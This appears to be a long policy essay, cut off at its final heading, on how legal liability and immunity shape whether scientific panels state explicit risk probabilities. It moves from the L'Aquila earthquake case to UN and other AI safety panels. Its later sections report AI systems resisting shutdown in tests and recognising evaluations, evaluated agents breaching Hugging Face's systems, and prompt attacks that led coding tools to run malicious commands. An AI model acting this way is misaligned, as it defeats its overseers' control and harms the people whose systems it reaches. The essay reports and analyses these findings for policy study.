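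California's Government Code section 8657 gives council members the same immunities as state employees who do similar work. Anyone who presents a prediction to the council counts as a member until the council decides whether the prediction is scientifically valid. Italy's head of civil protection threatened to report Giampaolo Giuliani. Under the California law, Giuliani could have presented his radon measurements to the council with these immunities, but they might not have covered what he told residents.

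The council's members may not be immune from prosecution, although Science News described them that way. Section 955.1 concerns liability for injuries, is in the part of the code on claims against public bodies, and does not mention crimes, so a Californian adviser charged with manslaughter could not safely rely on it.

Courts can also narrow an immunity. In *Morris v. Marin County* (1977), a California court ruled that a duty imposed by law could override the immunity that local governments had for issuing permits or failing to enforce safety rules. Margerum's association then asked the state's attorney general whether a government could lose its immunity for the design of a public building because of new information about earthquake hazards. The attorney general's office replied that it could not give a definitive answer without specific facts, which would have done little to reassure an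 official deciding whether to put a new hazard estimate in writing.

### Whether protected officials speak more plainly

Margerum's study offers some evidence about how officials behave when they lack full protection. Under the law at the time, a local government that knew about a dangerous building was more exposed to liability than one that had never inspected it. A government that adopted a safety rule could become liable for failing to carry it out. Margerum concluded that governments therefore had an incentive to avoid such rules, or to word them so that they created no duty. This resembles defensive vagueness, though in local laws rather than forecasts.

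But only a few officials had noticed any concern about liability for earthquake hazards, and Margerum judged its current effect "negligible". The researchers had interviewed officials in six places, five of which had recently had an earthquake, and sent questionnaires to up to five officials in each of 88 local governments in Alaska, California, Utah and Washington. Most officials did not want the law changed to encourage local governments to act. In nearly all the places that had recently had an earthquake, however, officials had considered liability, and in some cases this had influenced what they did.

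If officials are not worried about liability, giving them immunity will not change much. But these answers are nearly fifty years old and mostly concern building safety. The researchers asked officials about their experiences and did not compare the wording of local laws in places with different legal exposure. Margerum expected liability to become more important as lawsuits became more common and visible.

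Jennifer Bauer, a landslide researcher interviewed by EARTH Magazine, was protected from lawsuits when she mapped landslides for the North Carolina Geological Survey. Her team's maps still carried large disclaimers saying that they were for information only and not for assessing specific risks. The private firm she later started does not have state protection, and it carries liability insurance and limits its liability in its contracts. The disclaimers on the state maps may have been accurate, because the maps showing where landslides were likely covered only natural ones, so even a protected assessor can have good reasons to add qualifications.

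The Californian council's 2009 earthquake estimate is a better example of plain speaking under immunity, although the council's protocol also required a number. Under *Public Resources Code section 2803*, California's plan for responding to earthquake predictions must include strategies for false alarms and peer review involving the council. Advisers who expect colleagues to check their work and officials to plan for errors may speak plainly even without immunity. Comparing the council's statements before and after its members gained immunity would help separate the effect of immunity from these other influences, if enough statements survive.

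### Shields that cover only some statements

In England and Wales, the Defamation Act 2013 gives privilege to peer-reviewed statements in scientific and academic journals. The statement must concern a scientific or academic matter, and the journal's editor and at least one independent expert must have reviewed its merit. The author loses the privilege if she acted with malice. The privilege could help a scientist if a company sues her for calling its product dangerous. It would not help her if a bereaved family sued her for calling a volcano safe, because it covers only defamation claims, which concern harm to reputation. Peer review is also too slow for urgent warnings.

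In the United States, pilots and others in aviation can send confidential reports of errors and near misses to NASA, which removes their names. The Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates pilots, generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it within ten days. Accidents and crimes are excluded. Because the system offers both confidentiality and the waiver, the number of reports cannot show which one leads pilots to report.

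Confidential reporting in aviation encourages people to be open with experts, but passengers do not learn which pilot made a mistake. Italy's earthquake forecasts are already shared in a similar way, going to officials but not to residents. A confidential reporting system could help a panel learn from its errors, but it might not make the panel's public statements any clearer.

Many American states prevent patients from using a doctor's apology as evidence against her, but most of these laws cover expressions of sympathy and not admissions of fault. A patient's lawyer may still use her explanation of what went wrong, so a doctor who fears a lawsuit has a reason to say she is sorry and leave out the explanation, which would tell the patient most. Such a law might reduce lawsuits without making doctors more explicit, so counting claims would not show whether it improved what they say.

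### Conditions that reward explicit statements

The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 created the best-known American safe harbour for forecasts. It protects a company manager from investors' lawsuits over a forecast if she identifies it as a forecast and adds meaningful cautions about what could make the results differ. Investors also lose if they cannot prove that she knew the forecast was false. Lawmakers wanted companies to publish more forecasts, but the requirement for meaningful cautions also affects how companies word them. For example, a company that buys a vital part from a single supplier should mention that supplier in its cautions.

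But once a court has accepted a caution as meaningful, lawyers have a good reason to copy it. "Competition may affect our results" is true of almost every company, so investors learn very little from it. To find out whether the law produces specific warnings, researchers could check whether a company's cautions change when its risks change, and whether they differ from those of its competitors. Counting forecasts would not show this, and protection does not necessarily lead to more of them, since companies published fewer after the court decision that reduced some firms' exposure to American lawsuits. A safe harbour for earthquake forecasters could likewise encourage stock warnings if adding "earthquakes are inherently uncertain" to every bulletin were enough to qualify.

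Margerum proposed a condition that would be harder to meet with a stock phrase. A local government in an earthquake zone would keep its immunity for injuries caused by dangerous public property in an earthquake only if it inspected all such property within a year. Within another year, it would have to adopt a plan for reducing the dangers it found, and then follow that plan reasonably closely. An assemblyman introduced a bill along these lines in March 1979. The bill would have given governments a reason to look for hazards rather than avoid learning about them. But governments could still have written undemanding plans, because they would have chosen the repairs and the timetable themselves.

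The earlier model of an assessor's personal losses helps show why conditions matter. With its original figures, including the 0.01 chance of a disaster, she loses 4.95 by raising an alarm. Suppose the penalty of 1000 for having published the number consists of 500 from criminal punishment, 250 from damages and 250 from bad press, and the penalty of 200 for having been vague consists of 100, 50 and 50 from the same sources.

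| Shield | Expected cost of the number | Expected cost of a vague statement | Cheapest for her |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 3 | Vague statement |
| Indemnity for damages | 7.5 | 2.5 | Vague statement |
| Immunity from criminal and civil cases | 2.5 | 1.5 | Vague statement |
| Safe harbour against damages only, if she publishes the number | 7.5 | 3 | Vague statement |
| Safe harbour against criminal and civil cases, if she publishes the number | 2.5 | 3 | Explicit probability |

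With these invented figures, full immunity does not make her explicit, because it also protects her vague statement and she still expects more bad press if she gives the number. The broad safe harbour works because she loses its protection if she is vague. Full immunity would be enough if her loss from bad press over the number were less than 150. This is possible, because the volcano experiments by Jenkins and colleagues suggest that a number can damage a speaker's credibility less than the word "unlikely".

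### Proposals for Italian warning operators

In November 2012, seventeen days after the L'Aquila convictions, Italian doctors gained partial protection from criminal charges, though parliament had been debating the change because of defensive medicine. Valbonesi and colleagues explain that doctors who followed guidelines and good practices accepted by the scientific community were no longer criminally liable for slight negligence. They could still face charges for gross negligence. A 2017 law added a formal process for validating medical guidelines.

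The defence in the L'Aquila case asked the Court of Cassation to extend the 2012 rule to other people who manage risks. Valbonesi and colleagues wrote that the medical rules still did not cover the operators of Italy's tsunami warning centre. They hoped the centre's protocols would partly fill this gap. Each rule in the protocols would have to specify whether, when and how to act. National and international scientists would have to approve the rules, because the centre writes them and a court might use them to judge its staff.

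The proposal also gives the centre a legal reason to be open about uncertainty. Its guidelines would describe the limits of current knowledge and the points on which experts disagree. An operator accused of a mistake could use them to show that the science was uncertain at the time. But the proposal concerns how judges should interpret existing law, so it does not guarantee this protection.

*Between Necessity and Legal Responsibility* recommends similar protocols for earthquake early warning, along with disclaimers that state the service's limits and who is responsible for each part. A disclaimer could not excuse operators for their own errors, such as poor maintenance, because people cannot sign away the law's protection of life. It could at least make users aware that some alerts will be wrong or arrive too late.

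One argument in the study is that a message without safety instructions is not a true precaution in criminal law, so its sender would not be criminally negligent if the message were wrong. This could encourage vagueness, because an operator who believed it might think it safer to announce "strong shaking expected" than to tell people what to do. The L'Aquila case is a reason not to rely on the argument, because the courts convicted De Bernardinis over an interview in which he gave no safety instructions.

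### What shields cost

Broad legal immunity can leave victims without a remedy. If Chile had applied an immunity like the one in section 955.1 to tsunami warnings, its government agencies might have escaped responsibility for the death of Mario Segundo Ovando Garcés, even though the navy admitted errors.

A country can protect individual scientists and still let victims claim against the state. After mudslides struck the Russian town of Tyrnauz in 2000, the European Court of Human Rights held that Russia had violated the right to life. The ruling rested partly on the authorities' failure to inform residents adequately or evacuate them in time, and it did not require any scientist to be imprisoned.

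Compensating victims without having to find a culprit could also reduce the pressure to prosecute. *Between Necessity and Legal Responsibility* argues that Italian courts impose mild and often suspended sentences after natural disasters, but ensure that victims receive compensation. Scott Burns, an engineering geologist at Portland State University, told EARTH Magazine that compulsory insurance against many hazards, as in New Zealand, might take pressure off researchers. Gerrard replied that premiums could be very high and that insurance could encourage people to build in dangerous places. New Zealand's insurance also did not stop its workplace regulator from prosecuting GNS Science.

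Careless assessors would also have less reason to improve. With full immunity, for example, GNS would have faced no fine for failing to consult its helicopter operators properly. Margerum likewise thought liability could become a significant incentive for local governments to make their own buildings safer.

Residents might trust protected assessors less if they think a seismologist who cannot be sued has no reason to be careful. They might also trust her more, because she has less reason to slant her statement. Researchers could test this by adapting the volcano experiment and telling half the participants that the volcanologist has immunity.

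The usual reply to these objections is that legal protection can exclude bad faith and gross negligence. Italian civil law already limits liability for especially difficult technical work to gross negligence, and criminal judges can use the same idea as a guide. In a 2013 medical case, the Court of Cassation considered how far the defendant departed from the proper rule, how capable he was of handling the risk, whether he acted urgently and how foreseeable the harm was.

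On these tests, De Bernardinis might have been guilty of gross negligence. The discharge-of-energy theory was badly wrong, and no emergency required him to reassure people before the experts had met. The scientists who hedged would have had a stronger defence. But deciding this might have taken a full trial, and the scientists could have waited years for the result. Legal protection with an exception for gross negligence therefore protects careful assessors from conviction more reliably than from prosecution.

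Excluding bad faith from a legal shield could encourage assessors to be explicit. If a seismologist publishes the same probability that she wrote in her notes, she can easily show that she was honest. If her notes put the chance at 1 in 500 and she told residents only that nobody can predict earthquakes, she has more to explain. She might respond by no longer writing down her estimates, so the shield should also ensure that calculating a probability exposes her to no more liability than not calculating one.

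### Designing a shield for explicit statements

Legal protection is most likely to get assessors to state explicit probabilities if it covers criminal charges as well as lawsuits and protects everyone who contributes to the estimate, including unpaid advisers. California's original immunity protected only the governor, so it would have done little to reassure a seismologist who feared liability. Protection should also apply equally to high and low published probabilities, or assessors will have a reason to over-warn.

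To qualify for protection, an assessor should have to state the event, the period, the probability and how uncertain that probability is, and publish her method. If the science does not support a number, she should be able to qualify by explaining why, so that she is not forced to invent one. The explanation would have to refer to the specific hazard, because otherwise lawyers would put the same paragraph in every bulletin. Independent scientists should approve the format in advance. A judge could then check most of the conditions by reading the bulletin, and dismiss a case early unless there was evidence of bad faith or gross negligence.

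A panellist who dislikes these conditions can still decline to serve. The institution should therefore have a duty to publish on a regular schedule, as the international commission recommended for Italy's earthquake forecasts. Individual scientists would then not have to decide during a crisis whether to speak.

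## The legal exposure of AI panels and how they state risk now

Members of the United Nations' scientific panel on artificial intelligence probably already have broad legal protection. A UN treaty protects independent experts from lawsuits and prosecution over what they say while carrying out a task for the organisation. If fear of liability were the main reason AI experts don't publish a probability of catastrophe, this panel should be more willing than most to publish one, but its first report did not include one.

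### The UN panel and its mandate

The UN General Assembly established the panel "within the United Nations" in resolution A/RES/79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). Its 40 members serve "in their personal capacity", so they do not represent governments or employers. UN employees cannot be members, and no more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation. The panel analyses existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI in one report a year, and in shorter briefs when it sees a need. It may not recommend policies or cover military uses.

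More than 2,600 people applied to join the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, according to its *FAQ*. The General Assembly appointed 40 of them for a term running from 12 February 2026 to 11 February 2029, according to IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI*. The members elected the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner Maria Ressa as co-chairs. UN staff run the secretariat, but the UN does not review or approve the findings, so governments cannot weaken the panel's wording line by line, as they can with the IPCC's summaries.

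This independence leaves the members responsible for what they publish. In its preliminary report of July 2026, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) named all 40 members, accepted responsibility for the content and stated that the report did not represent the UN's views. Anyone suing over the report would probably sue the members, because the UN has its own immunity.

### Immunity for words spoken on a UN mission

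Section 22 of the Convention on the Privileges and Immunities of the United Nations, adopted in 1946, protects experts who perform missions for the UN without being its officials. National authorities cannot arrest them during the mission, and courts cannot hear any criminal or civil case over what they said, wrote or did as part of it. The immunity for their words continues after the mission ends. If the L'Aquila scientists had been advising the UN on these terms, Italian prosecutors could not have tried them for what they said at the meeting without the UN's agreement.

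The UN can waive an expert's immunity because the immunity exists for the UN's benefit, not the expert's. Under Section 23, the Secretary-General has a right and a duty to waive it when he believes that it would impede justice and that waiving it would not harm the UN's interests.

The International Court of Justice has interpreted Section 22 in two advisory opinions. The first, in 1989, concerned Dumitru Mazilu, a Romanian who was writing a report on human rights and young people for a UN sub-commission. Romania said he was too ill to work, kept him from travelling to Geneva, and argued that the convention did not protect him in his own country. The court unanimously disagreed. It held that Section 22 covers anyone the UN has entrusted with a mission, whether or not the person is paid, has a contract or travels. The section applies even against the expert's own government, unless that government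 made a valid reservation when it joined the convention.

The second opinion, in 1999, was about a press interview. In 1995 the magazine *International Commercial Litigation* quoted Param Cumaraswamy, a Malaysian lawyer and the UN's special rapporteur on the independence of judges and lawyers, in an article about the Malaysian courts. Companies sued him for defamation in Malaysia, and the first two claimed 30 million ringgit each (about US$12 million at the time). The Secretary-General determined that Cumaraswamy had spoken as special rapporteur, but the Malaysian government did not pass this finding on to the courts, which let the case continue.

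The International Court of Justice found, by 14 votes to 1, that Cumaraswamy was immune. Talking to journalists had become a normal part of a rapporteur's work, and the article had mentioned his UN post several times. The court also held that national judges must give the Secretary-General's finding the greatest weight and can set it aside only for the most compelling reasons. They must decide at the start of a case whether immunity applies. This would spare an expert the long wait that the L'Aquila scientists went through, although Cumaraswamy had already been fighting lawsuits for more than two years. The court added that people harmed by a UN agent could still seek compensation from the UN through its own procedures.

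Neither the resolution nor the FAQ gives the legal status of the AI panel's members, so Section 22's coverage of them is an inference. The Mazilu opinion strongly supports it. The court noted that the UN had set up many committees within the organisation whose members served in a personal capacity, such as the International Law Commission, and that in practice it treated those members as experts on mission. The General Assembly described the AI panel in almost the same words as the court used for those committees.

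The protection has limits, and Ressa came close to one at the United Nations briefing that launched the report on 1 July. A reporter asked what the panel would do if governments and companies ignored it. According to an automatic transcript, she introduced part of her answer with "This is me speaking not as a panel chair". Cumaraswamy was immune because he had spoken as special rapporteur, so a remark that a co-chair expressly makes as a private person might not be protected. The Secretary-General would be the first to decide whether it was. António Guterres's term ends at the end of 2026, so his successor would make that decision for most of the members' term.

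Immunity also doesn't protect members from penalties outside court. An employer could still pass a member over for promotion, for example, or a company could stop funding her laboratory.

### Who might take an AI panel to court

If humanity went extinct, no one would be left to sue a panel for underestimating the risk, but a smaller catastrophe would leave survivors who could. Suppose a panel calls AI-assisted cyberattacks on hospitals unlikely, and one then kills several hundred patients. The patients' families would have to show that a report written for governments had caused those particular deaths. Italian judges linked De Bernardinis's television interview to deaths in L'Aquila by asking what each victim had heard and then done. But L'Aquila's residents were deciding whether to sleep outdoors that night, and few people make such a direct decision after reading about AI.

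A company that thinks a panel has damaged its reputation is a more likely plaintiff, as in Cumaraswamy's case. In September 2026 the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published a brief with OpenAI's name in the title. It covered an incident that summer in which AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating breached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The panel's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), said the immediate lesson was that "basic cybersecurity practices were overlooked".

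Giving an overall probability of catastrophe does not accuse any company, so fear of being sued should make the panel's members more guarded about individual companies than about overall probabilities. In September, however, they criticised practices in an incident involving two named companies, and their press release gave no overall probability.

The panel's July report is less clear on this point. The panel named Anthropic when describing how well the company's Mythos model finds software flaws. It did not name the company behind a chatbot that a mother had described to the US Congress in connection with her 14-year-old son's death. It also did not name a social media platform whose recommendations had reportedly favoured one presidential candidate. Fear of a defamation claim could explain both omissions, but so could fairness, since the platform disputed the findings and the harm attributed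 to chatbots had led to litigation.

### Bodies without UN immunity

Bengio also chairs the International AI Safety Report, which grew out of a summit in Britain in November 2023. The British government has hosted its secretariat, and more than 100 experts contributed to the 2026 edition. The page *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) lists the members of the panel that 30 countries, the European Union and the UN nominated to advise the chair on the report's content.

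The UN nominated an adviser but did not give the Safety Report's writers their task, so they probably cannot rely on Section 22. Their protection depends on their employers, contracts and national laws, so a Canadian professor and a British civil servant could work on the same chapter with quite different legal cover. The report has also carried a disclaimer giving its chair, Bengio, ultimate responsibility for the content. He therefore has more responsibility for the Safety Report than for the UN panel's work, and probably less protection.

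The EU's AI Act provides for a scientific panel of independent experts to advise the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models. If the experts suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, they can send the office a "qualified alert" with their reasons. The office can then demand information from the developer or evaluate the model. A careless alert could therefore cost a company money more directly than anything the UN panel publishes.

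The Act requires the experts to be impartial and to protect confidential information, but it does not give them immunity. A separate EU protocol protects EU officials and other servants for what they say in their official capacity, but it probably doesn't cover outside experts. A company harmed by an alert might prefer to sue the EU rather than the expert, because the EU must compensate for damage caused by its institutions and servants. An expert could still reasonably wonder whether she would have to defend herself in a national court.

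Even so, the EU panel's alerts would be hard to compare with the UN panel's reports. An alert is about one model and goes to a regulator. The experts writing it have to be specific about that model, and they have no particular reason to estimate the chance of catastrophe from AI as a whole.

### Penalties for developers under California's SB 53

SB 53, a California law that took effect in January 2026, forbids developers of the most powerful AI models from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from those models or about how they manage it. The state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation from developers with annual revenue above $500 million. A statement made in good faith does not break this rule if it was reasonable in the circumstances.

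The law defines catastrophic risk more precisely than the panels do. The law defines it as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must be of a certain kind, such as a model helping to make biological weapons or evading its developer's control.

Suppose a developer's own staff put the chance of such an incident next year at 1 in 100. If the company publishes that figure and explains how staff reached it, the good-faith exception should protect it, even if other experts disagree. If it calls the risk negligible, it has made the kind of statement the law was written to punish. If it says only that it cannot rule out a catastrophe, the attorney general might argue that this misleads people by hiding a known estimate, but the statement is true, so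 the case would be much harder to win. The rule deters false reassurance well but does less to deter defensive vagueness.

The law also requires a large developer to publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments when it releases a new frontier model, so it can't stay silent. The summaries don't have to include a probability.

The penalty is small. The UN panel reported annualised revenue of $47 billion for Anthropic, or about $1 million every 11 minutes. Such a company would probably worry more about the bad publicity from a finding that it had misled people than about the fine. Developers also have a commercial reason to play down risks, and they have access to test results that outsiders lack, so their wording would be a poor guide to how liability affects an independent panel.

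### How the panels word catastrophic risk

The July report's main statement on catastrophe is that the gap between AI's improving capabilities and the methods for managing its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". The table compares this with other statements by the two panels.

| Statement | Where it appeared | Probabilities of catastrophe consistent with it |
|---|---|---|
| The gap "may lead to catastrophic outcomes" | UN panel, July 2026 | Anything above zero |
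| There are "no scientific guarantees" that AI agents will obey instructions | UN panel, July 2026 | Anything above zero |
| The risk of losing control "grows significantly" as AI systems gain autonomy | UN panel, July 2026 | Anything above zero, as long as it is rising |
| The brief does not predict severe loss of control, or treat that uncertainty as evidence that AI will stay controllable | UN panel, September 2026 | Almost anything between 0 and 100% |
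| Some experts consider loss of control "implausible", others "likely to occur" | International AI Safety Report, 2025 | From close to zero to more than half, depending on the expert |

"No scientific guarantees" is similar to "we can never exclude a large earthquake". Both would be true whether the chance of disaster were 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 3. Bengio used the same construction in an interview with UN News (2026), where he spoke of what science "currently cannot" guarantee.

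Alongside these phrases, the panel reported evidence that AI systems had broken safety instructions in laboratory tests to avoid being shut down, and that some could recognise when someone was testing them. Readers can learn from this that one route to catastrophe has become more plausible, but not whether the panel's members had in mind a risk as small as that of a plane crash or as large as that of losing a coin toss.

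The panel was willing to publish numbers on some subjects. It reported that attackers had tricked AI coding tools into running malicious commands in up to 84% of attempts. It also published forecasts of AI's effect on the economy that differed by a factor of ten. It cited a survey of economists and other experts whose median forecast was that AI would add roughly 1.2% a year to American productivity by 2030, or 1.9–2.0% if AI advanced rapidly. Researchers have also surveyed AI experts about the chance of human extinction, but the panel did not report any of the experts' answers.

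This difference could mean that panels avoid numbers when deaths are at stake, as we would expect if they feared blame. It could also reflect the quality of the evidence. Statisticians have measured productivity for decades and will be able to check the forecasts for 2030, but nobody has a record of past AI catastrophes from which to estimate a rate.

The September brief is more specific about what could go wrong. According to the press release, the panel considers control lost when people have no dependable way to steer, limit or shut down an AI system that acts on its own. It found that three conditions for this had come together in the Hugging Face incident: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it warned readers not to take comfort from that, whereas De Bernardinis had reassured people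 at L'Aquila. The warning makes the brief hard to mistake for reassurance, but it does not show how large the panel thinks the risk is.

The International AI Safety Report has described the range of expert opinion in words. e-mc2.gr's *What International AI Safety report says on jobs, climate, cyberwar and more* quotes the 2025 edition as saying that some experts consider loss of control implausible, some consider it likely, and others see a modest likelihood that deserves attention because the outcome would be so severe. This is close to a calibrated hedge because it shows how far experts disagree. But it omits how many experts hold each view, and readers would judge the risk differently if 5% of experts called it likely than if 60% did.

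The 2026 edition, published in February, says that current AI systems lack the capabilities to cause a loss of control but are improving in relevant ways, such as working autonomously. It gives no overall probability either. It describes systems escaping everyone's control with no clear way of regaining it, a more extreme event than the one the UN panel defined in September. A single probability for "loss of control" would therefore mean little without a definition and a time period.

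### The reasons the co-chairs gave

The UN panel did not explain in its report why it gave no probability of catastrophe. Its co-chairs came closest to explaining this at the July briefing, where Ressa described how 40 scientists had to agree. "You build toward the center," she said, and she called the result "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". The most contested findings needed the most evidence and negotiation.

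This can produce a vague sentence even when no one fears liability. Suppose, with invented figures, that the most optimistic of the 40 members puts the chance of an AI catastrophe this century at 0.1%, the median member at 5% and the most worried at 50%. The highest minimum they would all accept is 0.1%. A panel that publishes only what everyone accepts could write "at least 1 in 1,000", which most members would find misleadingly low, or it could write that catastrophe "may" happen, which is easier to sign.

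However, the General Assembly's resolution does not require consensus. In its disclaimer, the panel called the report a "broad consensus" and said no member had to endorse every point, a looser standard than the one Ressa described. The panel also says that its mandate includes documenting scientific disagreements. It did this for the economic forecasts by printing several conflicting figures, and it could have done the same for catastrophe without agreeing on a single number. Consensus therefore explains the lack of a joint estimate better than the lack of a range.

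Bengio stressed uncertainty, telling reporters that AI progress might soon stall or might speed up as companies use AI to build its successors. Some people in those companies thought that AI could match the best human researchers within 18 months to two years, but he was "agnostic". His wording was honest if he had no more precise belief.

An AFP reporter asked whether the panel should at least warn that a certain direction could mean the end of humanity. Bengio answered that the panel had to keep evidence separate from preferences because mixing them distorts the truth, and he mentioned the political wrangling over the IPCC's summaries. A probability of catastrophe is a scientific estimate, but he may have expected governments to treat it as a recommendation. The panel was also short of time. Ressa said the members had written the report in about a month and a half.

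Neither co-chair mentioned lawsuits or prosecution. This is only weak evidence that they weren't afraid of being sued, because experts who are afraid may not want to admit it at a press conference. But the seismologists who run Italy's forecasting system complained about their unclear legal position in a technical paper, which suggests that scientists will raise the problem openly when it bothers them enough.

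Both co-chairs have made stronger statements about risk on their own than the panel did. Global Issues' *‘The science is here’* (2026) quotes Ressa as saying that the risks to societies, security and the human species are already "too high". In 2023, before the panel existed, Bengio told the Australian broadcaster ABC that he put the chance of a catastrophic outcome at around 20%. Their stronger statements fit the consensus explanation better than the liability one, because fear of liability should have made Bengio at least as guarded when speaking for himself, especially without UN immunity.

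### What a comparison of the panels can show

The UN panel and the International AI Safety Report state catastrophic risk in similar ways, although UN immunity probably covers only the UN panel. This is some evidence that immunity alone does not lead a panel to publish a probability. Fear of liability could still have an effect, because a panel may have several reasons for leaving out a number.

There are only two bodies to compare, and they aren't independent of each other. Bengio leads or co-leads both. The UN panel cites the 2026 Safety Report repeatedly, including for its warning that policymakers must either act on thin evidence or wait until it may be too late. If fear of lawsuits had made the Safety Report's wording cautious, the UN panel might have adopted the wording without sharing the fear.

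The members' beliefs about their immunity also matter more than the immunity itself. The UN's public documents on the panel don't mention the immunity, and a computer scientist may never have heard of Cumaraswamy. A member who doesn't know she is protected will behave as if she weren't. Contributors to the Safety Report may feel safe without UN immunity because they have never heard of anyone suing over such a report. In that case the two groups would feel equally exposed, and we could learn nothing about liability by comparing them.

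The UN could create a better comparison by telling the members in writing that Section 22 covers them. The next annual report will inform a meeting of governments in New York in May 2027, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* page. If the members learned of their protection before drafting that report, a researcher could check whether it was more explicit about catastrophe than the first. The Hugging Face incident complicates this comparison, because it may have changed what the members believe as well as what they are willing to say.

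The researcher could separate the two by asking each member, before and after the UN's letter, for an anonymous probability of a defined catastrophe within a defined period. She would also ask members whether they would publish their figures under their own names, and whether they would support printing the panel's median and range. If members had figures but were willing to publish them only after learning they were immune, legal fear would be a likely cause of their earlier silence. If they were still unwilling to attach their names, they would more likely be worried about their reputations. If most of them could not give a figure even anonymously, the panel's "may" would accurately reflect what its members know.

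## Three answers on publishing AI catastrophe probabilities

An AI panel can withhold its probability of catastrophe because legal pressure would distort it, wait to publish until its members have legal protection, or publish now because the legal danger is small. The choice depends largely on who could sue the members and why panels have left such numbers out so far.

### Withholding the number

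The legal argument for withholding a probability is that panel members who expect a court to examine their estimates have a reason to move them to wherever blame seems least likely, which also moves the panel's joint figure. Suppose the members honestly believe the risk is 2% but publish 6%. A minister who knew they had tripled the figure could divide by three. If she doesn't know, she will pay for precautions that only a 6% risk would justify. A careful description of how people might lose control of AI systems would at least not give her false precision.

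This argument works only if the distortion is large, and its direction also matters. Fear of blame for a missed disaster would raise the estimated probability. EPS News' *The L'Aquila sentences* (2015) reported that legal exposure had made some scientists overly cautious, leading to "false or exaggerated alarms", but it gave no examples. Fear of being sued by companies that lose business over an alarming forecast would lower the estimate.

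Companies would have a weak case against a panel that published only an overall probability, at least in Britain. After the L'Aquila convictions, the British government explained to its scientific advisers when someone could sue them for negligence. According to the Government Office for Science's *Scientific advice to government*, courts rarely award damages for purely financial losses such as missed profits. A claim against a research institute and a government department over the 2007 outbreak of foot-and-mouth disease failed mainly for this reason. The owners of a guesthouse did win after an official carelessly threatened to close it unless they carried out building work, 90% of which was unnecessary. But that official was giving orders to a single business. A panel would be closer to his position if it called one company's model dangerous.

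Legal pressure is therefore more likely to raise an overall probability than to lower it, as with hazard warnings. Other pressures, such as fear of causing a false alarm or the need to satisfy the panel's most sceptical members, could still lower it. A reader would have trouble working out the combined effect.

But the same legal pressures affect words, so they are a poor reason to prefer words to numbers. A member who would raise 2% to 6% could also insist on "serious risk" instead of "small risk", and readers would find that harder to detect. Researchers could at least compare a panel's number with an anonymous survey of similar experts. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026), a paper on how language models communicate risk, cites earlier work showing that people who are weak at arithmetic often misread probabilities, but also that different people interpret the same verbal description very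 differently.

A stronger argument for withholding the number has nothing to do with liability. Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, point out that insurers estimate the risk of a car crash from past crashes, and scientists can estimate the risk from large asteroids using physics and records of small impacts. Neither method works for human extinction caused by AI, so forecasters have to rely on their own judgement.

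The results vary enormously. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a 2022 tournament in which forecasters spent months trying to persuade one another. The median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, but a quarter said 12% or more and another quarter said 0.25% or less. The median for "superforecasters", people with strong records on other questions, was 0.38%. Forecasters' past accuracy can't settle who is right either. If a forecaster never went below 1%, even for one-in-a-million events, it could take around a hundred million forecasts to show that she was worse than someone who did go lower.

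Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that scoring rules inflate the estimates. Under the logarithmic rule, a forecaster's penalty is −ln(*q*), where *q* is the probability she gave to whatever then happened. If a disaster happens, she loses 4.6 points for having said 1% and 9.2 for having said 0.01%. If it doesn't, she loses very little either way. They conclude that an unsure forecaster should choose the higher end of her range. But if she thinks 1% and 0.01% are equally plausible, she does best by reporting their average, about 0.5%. That is about half the higher figure and 50 times the lower one, but it is also her overall estimate, so the scoring rule hasn't inflated it.

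This does not answer their main objection, which is to governments restricting people's freedom, for example by limiting the release of open AI models, on the basis of a number that nobody can justify to the public. They do not object to such forecasts as academic work. *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply by a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, defends probabilities as a complement to scenarios and verbal predictions, and as a way to track who forecasts AI progress accurately.

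Both sides have a point, because the objection is much stronger for extinction than for smaller events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) asked about an event caused by AI that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median expert put the chance at 62%, the median superforecaster at 70% and the median member of the public at 35%. For an event like this, forecasters can draw on past cyberattacks and infrastructure failures, and people will still be alive to check the forecasts.

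### Waiting for a legal shield

Someone who wants legal protection first would say that panel members already have estimates, that ministers would benefit from them, and that only fear keeps the members from publishing. The OECD began a project on scientific advice after the L'Aquila convictions. In a report on the project, *Scientific Advice for Policymaking*, Sgard (2014) warned that scientists might change their behaviour as the risk of prosecution grew. He wasn't discussing AI, and he mostly recommended clearer procedures, not immunity.

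The weakest premise is that fear of liability is the only obstacle. The UN's AI panel gave no probability of catastrophe in its first report, although its members probably have legal immunity. With immunity, the panel would still need the broad consensus that Ressa described and an agreed method for calculating the risk. A government could also still refuse to fund or reappoint a scientist who had embarrassed it.

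A shield could indirectly help a panel reach consensus, because a single frightened member can block a number if every member has to agree. Suppose each of 40 members has a 5% chance of being too afraid of a lawsuit to sign, independently of the others. The chance that at least one refuses is 1 − 0.95<sup>40</sup>, or about 87%. If a shield halved each member's chance of refusing to 2.5%, the chance of at least one refusal would still be about 64%. If members could give separate estimates, the panel would lose only one of its 40 estimates for each refusal.

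A shield also takes time to enact, particularly if several countries have to change their laws. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI cited a study that found that the length of certain software tasks AI systems can complete doubles every four to seven months. If that continued for two years while lawmakers debated, the tasks would become about 11 to 64 times as long. By then the members would have to estimate the risk from much more capable systems, and ministers would have gone two years without an estimate.

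A liability shield could still help, because some experts may decline to join a panel without one. Their estimates would then be missing no matter what the panel published. The panel could check this by asking people who turn down invitations whether liability was a reason.

### Publishing now

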